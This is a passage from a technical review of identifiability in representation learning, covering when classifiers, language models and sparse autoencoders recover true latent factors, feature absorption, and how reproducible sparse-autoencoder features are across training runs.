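The argument is nearly the same as the one for time-contrastive learning, except that it relates two networks to each other instead of relating one network to the true sources. It therefore shows that training is reproducible up to a linear map, but not that either network has found the latent factors.

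Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. For each pair of models, they searched for the linear combinations of the two representations that correlate most strongly. The last layers were much more correlated than three earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is only a rough test, since the models differ in size and don't make the same predictions. Even a small KL divergence between two language models' predictions doesn't guarantee similar representations, according to a result by Nielsen and colleagues cited in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026).

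### From predictions to the true factors

Relating the representation to the true factors requires assumptions about how the data arise. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the factors form a vector z of length 1, and so lie on a sphere. Each class c has its own point v_c on the sphere, and the factors of its images cluster around that point with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. A continuous function then turns z into an image, and different values of z always give different images.

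If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log ratio of the probabilities of classes c and c′ as

κ(v_c − v_c′)·z

An ideal classifier must output this ratio, which it computes from inner products with f(x). This gives the same kind of linear equations as before, with z in place of the second network's representation. If the class points vary in every direction, f(x) must be a linear function of z.

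In simulations with 100 classes and five true factors, a linear map from the representation explained 99.8 per cent of the factors' variance. This fell to 97.2 per cent with ten factors and 82.1 per cent with twenty, and photographs vary in far more than twenty ways. With five factors but much tighter clusters, it was 65.5 per cent. One likely reason is that the classifier then assigns nearly all the probability to one class for every image, so its loss hardly depends on where in the cluster the image lies.

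Reizinger and colleagues conclude that almost any classification task is enough to recover the latent factors up to a linear map. This claim is weaker than it sounds because it requires the class points to vary in every direction. If every class contains the same mix of colours, for example, colour doesn't help predict the class, and an ideal classifier can discard it.

Their own experiments on dSprites and Shapes3D are of this kind. The networks learned to recognise the object's shape, which is independent of the other factors in both data sets. But a linear readout from a convolutional network still predicted horizontal position in dSprites with a correlation of 0.99 (0.92 from the raw pixels) and viewing angle in Shapes3D with a correlation of 0.93 (0.04 from the raw pixels). Networks evidently keep much information that their task doesn't require, but the theorem can't explain why. The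 comparison also lacks an untrained network, which could already make some factors easier to read than they are from the raw pixels. A separate test on ordinary photographs did include untrained networks. Linear classifiers predicted most human-annotated properties better than chance from the trained networks, and could also predict a few, such as unusual brightness, from the untrained ones.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use this theorem to explain why representations often seem additive. They gave an image classifier pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the first two representations was close to the third, as expected if the representation is linear in the things shown. They report that this held across ten examples, but not when they added the raw pixels instead.

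They also point out two difficulties. The theorem assumes as many neurons as factors, but real networks probably represent more factors than they have neurons. And if a representation only added up simple concepts, "a blue triangle and a red square" would have the same representation as "a red triangle and a blue square". To tell them apart, the network must also encode which colour belongs to which shape, so a list of factors such as "blue" and "triangle" can't be complete.

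### Next-token predictors

Language models often have linear patterns in their representations. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, if one model has such a pattern, every model that makes the same predictions has it too. This explains why models might share the pattern, but not why it exists.

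They also dropped the requirement that the two models have the same number of dimensions and use all of them. Suppose a representation has three dimensions, but the differences between token vectors all lie in a plane. The component perpendicular to that plane never affects the predictions, so it can be any function of the text, however nonlinear. Two models with the same predictions therefore have to agree, up to a linear map, only on the part of the representation that affects the predictions.

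Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, relate the representation f(x) to the concepts behind a text, such as its topic, tense or sentiment. They treat each concept as a variable zᵢ with a few possible values and allow concepts to depend on each other. Under their assumptions, f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of log p(zᵢ|x), the log probabilities of each concept's values given the text so far. If the text makes the past tense 90 per cent likely and the present tense 10 per cent likely, tense contributes −0.11 and −2.30 to the mixture.

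One assumption is that the text so far leaves almost no uncertainty about any concept. Liu and colleagues consider this mild because earlier theorems allow no uncertainty at all, but ordinary language probably violates it. The words "She walked to the bank" don't establish whether the bank is a building or the side of a river, and the opening words of most texts don't establish the topic or sentiment. Uncertain concepts also tend to be correlated. If the topic turns out to be money, the bank is probably a building. Separate probabilities for each concept don't capture this correlation.

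### What a linear map leaves open

Researchers often test whether a network represents a factor by training a *linear probe*, a linear regression or classifier that predicts the factor from the representation. If the representation is an invertible linear map of the factors, probes can recover every factor perfectly, but each neuron may still mix all of them. If a random rotation maps 768 independent factors of equal variance to 768 neurons, a neuron's correlation with any particular factor is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04, even though the probes make no errors.

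Nothing in the prediction formula prevents such a rotation. Rotating every f(x) and every g(y) in the same way doesn't change the inner products, the predictions, or the usual penalty on squared weights. Getting one factor per neuron requires something else that makes the neuron axes special, as the diagonal covariance does in a VAE.

### What can fix the axes during training

Many hidden layers apply an *elementwise activation function* to each neuron separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A rotation before a ReLU can't generally be undone after it. If two neurons receive the non-negative factors a and b directly, ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the neurons instead receive (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, then a = 2, b = 0 gives (1.41, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (1.41, 0). Since a = 1, b = 1 also gives (1.41, 0), the next layer receives the same input in both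 cases.

ReLU thus distinguishes the neuron axes from all others, but it doesn't force each neuron to represent one factor. The network can add a large enough constant to both mixed inputs to keep them positive. ReLU then leaves them unchanged, and the next layer can subtract the constant, so the rotation again has no effect on the output. A task may also depend on a mixture of factors, which makes a neuron that computes the mixture useful. And a language model's final representation usually goes into the inner products without passing through an elementwise activation function.

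Another approach is to train a shared encoder on many tasks, give each task its own *head* (a small predictor on top of the shared code), and penalise each head for the number of latents it uses. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle et al., 2023) and *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero et al., 2023) study versions of this idea. If each task depends on only a few factors, the heads have to use more latents when the code mixes those factors.

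Suppose there are three factors (colour, size and position) and 30 tasks. Ten tasks predict different weighted sums of colour and size, ten use size and position, and ten use colour and position. With one latent per factor, each linear head needs two non-zero weights, or 60 in total. After a random rotation of the latents, each head would need three, or 90 in total. A penalty on non-zero weights therefore favours the disentangled code, although no task isolates a single factor and the factors are unlabelled.

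This works only if the tasks are varied enough. If there were only one task per pair of factors, the sparsest code would use the three answers themselves as latents, with one weight per head, and every latent would mix two factors. With all 30 tasks, using three of the answers as latents would take 84 weights, because each of the other 27 heads would usually need all three latents. If the tasks always used colour and size together in the same proportion, they would favour a single latent for that combination. The method finds the factors that make the tasks simple, which may differ from the ones a researcher had in mind.

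### Agreement between runs and agreement with the factors

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is *statistically identifiable* if every solution that minimises the training loss gives the same representation, and *structurally identifiable* if every such solution recovers the true factors. Both definitions allow a small error and some simple transformation, such as a rotation or a reordering. A structurally identifiable model is also statistically identifiable, but the reverse does not always hold, because every training run could learn the same wrong axes, as in the crossed-belt printer example.

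One proven form of statistical identifiability also covers hidden layers before the last one. The data often determine the network's ideal output, which for squared error is the average of the target given the input. If the layers after the representation hardly change small distances, the representation is fixed up to a rotation, a reflection, a shift and an error proportional to √(2L + L²), where L is zero if distances don't change at all. The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as L grows.

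To test agreement in practice, they compared independently trained networks of the same kind. The table gives the average distance between matched representations after different kinds of alignment, as a fraction of the representation's overall width. A masked autoencoder is a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image.

| Pair of networks | Best reordering of neurons | Best rotation | Best linear map | ICA, without matched examples |
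|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language models) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifiers) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

A rotation can always match two networks at least as well as a reordering of their neurons, but the gap is large in these networks, so their individual neurons are far from reproducible. ICA, which finds axes for each network separately, removes between a quarter and 60 per cent of the gap. For the Pythia models, even the best linear map leaves 60 per cent of the error that remains after reordering. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear agreement between language models as excellent, but that description fits the masked autoencoders better.

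To show that runs which agree have recovered the true factors, their theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, independent non-Gaussian factors and an image-generating process that is close to a local isometry. They tested this by applying ICA to the codes of ordinary autoencoders. On Shapes3D, the modularity score rose from 0.34 to 0.79, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. On MPI3D, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, while β-TCVAE scored 0.51. They selected the models using the true factors and took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so these are best-case results.

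When the true factors are unknown, one can still test whether the new axes are useful. Nelson and colleagues took a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells and trained decision trees on its ICA axes to detect whether an experiment had disabled a certain gene. They trained the trees on some laboratory plates and tested them on others. As a control, they replaced the ICA axes with randomly rotated ones, which preserve all the information. For all six genes, the ICA axes gave a higher probability of ranking an altered cell above an unaltered one, by 0.02 to 0.04 (for MTOR, 0.705 against 0.679). The choice of axes therefore matters for this task, though the test can't show that each axis corresponds to a single biological process.

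Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that agreement between runs is a prerequisite for recovering the true concepts, and that recovery can't be evaluated without access to those concepts. If two runs produce different features, they can't both have found the same true concepts.

Suppose a developer claims to have trained a classifier in which one neuron represents size. A probe that predicts size accurately doesn't support the claim, because it would work just as well if size were spread over every neuron. The developer has to explain what in the training makes the neuron axes special, and why this should favour size over a mixture of size and another factor. If the developer cites a sparse task head, the claim depends on which tasks the network learned. Retraining with new random seeds can show whether the neuron reappears. To show that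 it represents size, the developer also needs images in which size varies separately from the other factors, and has to say which other factors they tested.

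## Sparse autoencoders and the conditions for a unique dictionary

Linear ICA can undo a linear mixture of factors, but it finds at most one factor per neuron, and a language model probably represents far more concepts than a layer has neurons. To find these additional concepts, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a network's activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. SAEs rely on the assumption that only a few concepts are present in any one input. This sparsity assumption removes some of the ambiguity that the independence assumption leaves in VAEs, but having more latents than dimensions introduces a new ambiguity, and the sparsest description of the data can be wrong.

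### Superposition and the SAE objective

In this literature, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in French. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that small networks trained on synthetic data do this when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active.

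Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the activation measured along the second direction is −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU sets this to zero, so two dimensions are enough to tell which of the three features is active. The overlap is smaller in larger spaces. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that the expected cosine similarity of random directions shrinks with the square root of the dimension, which makes it about 0.04 in 768 dimensions.

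*Llama Scope* (2024) states the full hypothesis: an activation is a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a magnitude, only a few features are active at a time, and there are more features than dimensions. The paper mentions counterexamples, so the hypothesis is a working assumption.

An SAE computes a code z from an activation x and reconstructs x from the code:

z = ReLU(Wx + c) and x̂ = Dz + b

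The columns of D are the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where the second term, the L1 penalty, encourages most coefficients to be zero. The dictionary vectors usually have length 1, because otherwise doubling a vector and halving its coefficient would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this method to models such as Pythia-70M. The later TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input.

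### A different ambiguity

The VAEs of the 2019 study compressed 4,096 pixels into ten latents. A typical small SAE instead expands 768 numbers into 4,096 latents, of which perhaps 40 are active. The SAE's latents don't have to be independent, and its decoder is linear, while a VAE's is a deep network.

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues doesn't apply directly to SAEs. It relies on a nonlinear map that mixes the factors and a decoder that can undo this map, but an SAE's decoder can only add up fixed vectors. The theorem also assumes that each factor has a density, and a coefficient that is exactly zero on most inputs doesn't have one. A linear decoder could still undo a rotation, but the L1 penalty makes rotations detectable, as SlowVAE's penalty on absolute changes did.

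The new ambiguity arises because more vectors than dimensions are always linearly dependent, so some combination of them sums to zero. Adding the coefficients of that combination to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The three directions in the plane sum to zero, so if coefficients can be negative, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activation. Even someone who knew the dictionary couldn't tell whether the first two features were present or the third was present with a negative sign. When the dictionary must also be learned, different dictionaries may fit equally well. Liu and colleagues add that, in practice, several sparse solutions may fit a representation equally well, and some may capture noise instead of concepts.

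### When sparse codes and dictionaries are unique

The oldest condition uses the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k active latents each. Two such codes would differ in at most 2k entries, and the dictionary would map their difference to zero, so 2k or fewer of its vectors would be linearly dependent. The three directions in the plane have spark 3, so only codes with a single active latent are unique.

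Unfortunately, computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out. An easier quantity is the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two dictionary vectors. Codes with k active latents are unique if

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

For k = 40, the coherence would have to be below 1/79, or 0.013. But the Welch bound implies that any 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition.

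This doesn't make the codes ambiguous, because low coherence is sufficient but not necessary. A random dictionary of this size has spark 769, far more than the required 80. The spark condition, however, only concerns exact reconstruction, and real SAEs reconstruct approximately. The *restricted isometry property* covers that case. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, so that decoding nearly preserves lengths. For example, let two dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The code (1, −1) has length 1.41, but its reconstruction has length only 0.45. A small reconstruction error can therefore hide a large error in the code.

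The property limits how far two codes can differ. If two k-sparse codes both reconstruct x to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε. The difference between the codes has at most 2k non-zero entries, so if the property holds for such vectors, the length of that difference is at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

These results assume the dictionary is known. Learning it requires data with varied combinations of features. A theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) guarantees a unique dictionary, up to order and scale, from a suitable set of k·C(m, k)² examples, where m is the number of dictionary vectors and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With four vectors and k = 2, that is 72 examples. With 4,096 vectors and k = 40, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, most of which would never occur in language. *On the uniqueness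 and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) greatly relaxes these requirements. It allows noise, needs only a polynomial number of combinations, and shows that some dictionary vectors may be recoverable even if the spark condition fails.

### When the wrong dictionary is sparser

Suppose features A and B have orthogonal directions of length 1, each has coefficient 1 when active, and B occurs only with A. A *merged* dictionary keeps A but replaces B with M = (A + B)/√2:

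| Input | Probability | Code with A and B | Code with A and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.50 | nothing active | nothing active |
| A alone | 0.25 | A | A |
| A with B | 0.25 | A + B | √2 M |
| Average number of active latents | | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average L1 cost | | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the merged one, though wrong, has the lower loss for any positive λ. More data or a better optimiser therefore would not help. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but merging still frees one of its k active latents to represent something else.

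The merged dictionary can be sparser even if B sometimes occurs without A. If the SAE allows negative coefficients, this dictionary can represent B alone as √2 M − A, which takes two latents instead of one. It therefore needs fewer active latents on average when B occurs more often with A than without it. Its L1 penalty is lower on average when B occurs with A more than 2.4 times as often as without it.

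The example doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, because they require more varied data. B never occurs without A, and the coefficients never change. If the strengths of A and B varied independently, both dictionaries would need two latents for most inputs that contain both features, so counting active latents would favour neither. The data would determine A and the plane that contains both features, but B could point in any direction in that plane other than A's.

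Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this failure in trained SAEs and called it *feature absorption* (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). They first trained an SAE with four latents on four synthetic features with orthogonal directions, and it recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When they made a specific feature occur only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's dictionary vector became the sum of the two features' directions.

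They then looked for the same pattern in the language model Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words as known features. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, but it stayed inactive on "short", and a separate latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with the linear probe direction for "starts with S", but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction to the activation.

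To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero. This strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, and the effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent's vector. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity didn't eliminate it. An absorbed latent is a risky detector because its most active examples all look right and don't reveal the cases it misses. These gaps are easy to check for with first letters, but would be much harder to notice in a latent for deception.

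A sparse autoencoder can also lose specific features by merging them into a general one. *HiPACE* (2026) considers specific features that share a direction v, each with an additional direction of its own of length α. If the penalty counts active latents, representing k active features separately gives perfect reconstruction and a total loss of λk. Using a single latent for v reduces the penalty to λ but leaves a squared error of α²k, so the total loss is lower when α² is below λ(k − 1)/k. With λ = 0.1 and four active features, this happens when α is below about 0.27.

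### Stable dictionaries with ambiguous codes

Nelson and colleagues prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two training runs can learn the same dictionary but give different codes. Their Theorem 3.2 constructs a dictionary for which any continuous encoder has an alternative with the same sparsity and reconstruction error but different active latents on some inputs.

The construction puts four vectors in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and, up to rounding, 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes have two active latents, so a TopK objective scores them equally, although the second has a lower L1 penalty. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but the proof doesn't show that training produces one. All the vectors in the formal proof lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so they would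 make a very poor dictionary for real activations.

For a positive result, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property. Checking every combination of latents is hopeless, so they require the property only for latents active on either of two inputs that occur in the data. They also make two assumptions about the codes:

- Each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share, and any two latents sometimes occur in separate inputs that share no latents.
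- Among inputs with the same active latents, the coefficients vary in every direction.

The earlier features A and B violate both assumptions. When both hold, two SAEs with low reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues began to formalise the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They found that their original version of the second assumption was too weak and replaced it.

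Their *identifiable SAE* changes the TopK design by allowing negative coefficients, because an SAE without them needs two latents for opposite directions, and opposite vectors have the highest possible coherence. It also adds a penalty for departing from the isometry property. For two vectors, this penalty is their squared cosine similarity. A further version computes the code in five steps instead of one. The table shows agreement between runs that differ only in their seeds. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the dictionaries. The synthetic data come from a known random dictionary, and DINOv2 is an image network.

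| SAE | Overlap: synthetic | Overlap: Pythia-160M | Overlap: DINOv2 | Dictionary similarity: Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.813 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.873 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.858 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.797 |

On Pythia, the identifiable SAE raises the overlap from 0.398 to 0.526, or from roughly 23 to 28 shared latents out of 40. But the improvement comes from the negative coefficients, and adding the isometry penalty reduces it. The penalty helped when a slower search algorithm computed the codes from the learned dictionary (0.398 to 0.472), so it seems to improve the dictionary in a way the trained encoder doesn't use. On DINOv2, the penalty helped the encoder too. The five-step encoder was almost perfect on synthetic data but was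 the least stable version on real activations. Nelson and colleagues attribute this instability to difficulties in training.

The theory explains little of the stability on real activations. The inputs have length 1, and the identifiable SAE's squared error on Pythia is 0.179, so ε is about 0.42. Even with a perfect isometry, the earlier bound would allow two codes to differ by up to 0.85. The measured difference was only about a quarter of the codes' average length, so something besides the isometry property must make the codes similar across runs.

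### The geometry that each design assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design works only for concepts arranged in a particular way, and compares this to the 2019 conclusion that a model's biases have to match the data. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a plane, where a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. It can isolate a concept only if such a plane separates the concept from everything else. If a network represented "cold", "warm" and "hot" in order along a line, a ReLU latent could isolate "cold" or "hot" but not "warm". JumpReLU, which sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero, has the same limitation.

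In a TopK SAE the latents compete, so whether one is active also depends on the others. It can therefore separate some concepts that no plane can, if they lie at different angles. However, it activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues found, in experiments with synthetic data and real activations, that SAEs missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions. Their own design, SpaDE, allows for concepts that no plane can separate and concepts that need different numbers of dimensions, and it recovered concepts that the others missed.

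Liu and colleagues argue that representations mix the log probabilities of concepts. If so, an ordinary sparsity penalty would treat a concept that is certainly present as inactive, because its log probability is 0. Their method applies the penalty to the probabilities instead.

Some concepts may not have a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a circle. An SAE could represent the circle compactly, with a few latents that together span its plane, or with a separate latent for each day. In the first case, rotating the dictionary vectors within the plane would work just as well. On synthetic data with known curved concepts, SAEs came closest to the compact solution at about four active latents, which matched how the data were built. With more active latents, they spread each concept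 over many redundant ones.

This weakens the earlier argument that two runs with different features can't both be right. Bhalla and colleagues note that two dictionaries can be equally valid descriptions of the same circle. In that case the runs need to agree only on the circle, which a researcher who interprets one latent at a time may never see.

### Training on differences between inputs

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to use more informative data, much as the pairs algorithm for images does. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on the difference between the activations of two texts. In their example, both texts describe a round frame, but the frames differ in beauty (pretty or ugly), colour (pink or grey) and finish (matte or metallic). Three of the five concepts therefore change,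 and nobody has to record which ones.

If activations are linear in the concepts, everything that stays the same cancels:

f(x̃) − f(x) = A_V δ_V

Here V is the set of concepts that vary within the pairs, δ_V the amounts by which they change, and A_V the matrix of their directions. A model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but the researcher can choose pairs in which no more concepts vary than there are dimensions. If the directions of these concepts are also linearly independent, the null-space ambiguity disappears. Reconstruction alone then determines the changes up to an invertible linear map, provided the changes span all the varying concepts.

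Sparsity removes the remaining linear map. Joshi and colleagues require that, for every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must, taken together, change all the others, and that the amounts of change vary continuously. A wrong mixture of concepts would then make the average change less sparse, so the sparsest solution recovers the concepts up to order and scale. The theorem assumes the researcher knows how many concepts vary and how many change on average, though the experiments suggest the method still works reasonably well with too many latents.

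A pair of inputs helps rule out the merged dictionary if one contains A alone and the other contains both features. Their difference is B, which takes one latent in the true dictionary and two in the merged one. Such pairs have to be common enough, however. If the coefficients are always 1 and the pairs are drawn at random from the earlier table, B changes alone in 12.5 per cent of them and together with A in 25 per cent, so the merged dictionary would again need fewer active latents on average. The assumption that changes vary continuously excludes this case, and a researcher could also avoid it by choosing the pairs deliberately. Neither approach can detect a concept that never changes within a pair.

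### Fine-tuning a model around a fixed dictionary

Another remedy is to change the language model instead of the SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as a potential path to identifiable features. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) took the first step in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions makes its predictions worse, so they kept the SAE fixed and trained small additions to the model's weights. This removed 30 to 55 per cent of the increase in loss.

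Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, also constrain the dictionary, in their case to address interference between features. If a network measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, raising one feature's coefficient by 5 changes the measured value of another by 5 times the cosine similarity between their directions. Miller et al. first fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents while penalising the squared cosine similarities between dictionary vectors. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems.

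Stronger penalties made the dictionary more nearly orthogonal without significantly changing accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one example, Miller and colleagues swapped the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model correctly answered 624 to the same problem, now about Aquaman. They report that stronger penalties made interventions more isolated in similar tests with 12 first-name features and 3,960 problems.

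The penalty would also work against the merged dictionary, since A and M have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0 for A and B. But it would also separate features whose true directions overlap. Barez and colleagues write that low coherence gives each activation a unique feature representation, which is more than these experiments establish. The penalty lowers the average overlap, while the coherence condition depends on the largest. With 20 active latents, the condition requires every pair to have a cosine similarity below 0.026. The Welch bound for 65,536 vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is 0.020, so nearly all pairs would have to be close to that bound.

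Fine-tuning avoids the question of whether the SAE has found the model's true features, because the adapted model has to pass its activations through the SAE's dictionary. But the adapted model differs from the original, which may have used different features.

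## Tests of sparse autoencoders: repeated training, known features and steering

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. They rely on indirect tests, similar to those Locatello and colleagues applied to VAEs in 2019. They retrain SAEs with different seeds, test them on artificial data with known features, and check whether high scores correlate with success at practical tasks.

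### Agreement between runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the dictionary vectors and once on the encoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

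Two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted well where it would be active. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features.

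Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that high agreement is possible with the right design. They measured agreement with the MCC score, using cosine similarities between dictionary vectors instead of correlations. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80 on Pythia-160M, far above the roughly 0.15 expected from two random dictionaries of that size.

The same two SAEs could have an average similarity of 0.80 and an overlap of 42 per cent, for example if 42 per cent of the latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.65. But the agreement in Song and colleagues' experiment was probably higher than that, since 83 per cent of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. They used a different layer and half as many latents, and for each design they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement.

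The two papers also differ on which design is more stable. Song and colleagues found the most agreement with TopK and a variant called BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, agree with Paulo and Belrose. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each latent, counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a close match. They call a latent *stable* if at least 95 per cent of those runs contain a match, and *unstable* if at most 5 per cent do (here, no more than four runs). The table compares designs with about 60 active latents. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

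| SAE | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs the activations worst. Rare latents may explain part of the conflict. In Song and colleagues' experiments, many of the ReLU SAE's latents were rarely active, and their poor agreement between runs lowered the average.

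Stability also differs from correctness. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, Song and colleagues found that a TopK dictionary matched the true one with an MCC of 0.97, and a ReLU dictionary with only 0.63. Runs can also disagree even when each closely matches the true features. When they gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, its match with the truth was 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77 because the surplus latents differed, whereas surplus latents in a VAE can switch off.

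### What the unstable latents contain

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter less than stable ones. Unstable latents are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents, and often respond to word fragments or punctuation. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

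The unstable latents of different runs also occupy much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial example, in which they gave 80 features unrestricted directions in 32 dimensions and put another 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. As with the circle of weekdays, several sets of vectors can describe the same plane, and each run learns its own set.

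This resembles the rotation problem in VAEs, except that it affects only part of the code. It's less clear how much of the instability in real models this explains. In GPT-2, the subspace of unstable latents has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768. Finding such a large subspace again in another training run is weak evidence about any individual feature. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

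Paulo and Belrose instead explain this by training getting stuck in different local optima. If they are right, better training could help, but if several dictionaries fit equally well, no amount of training can choose between them. Comparing seeds can't separate the two explanations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for longer, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens, so longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough.

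More data also helps up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 17 per cent with 25 million and 29 per cent with 50 million. For ReLU SAEs it rose from 28 to 47 per cent. Reconstruction was close to the reference with far fewer tokens, and most other scores didn't improve steadily with more data.

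These figures may overstate agreement between independent runs. Two of the three matched pairs of latents that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same initial weights. The paper also proves that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features as both samples grow. But the proof assumes that all the best solutions have the same features, which is the property in dispute.

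### Dictionary size

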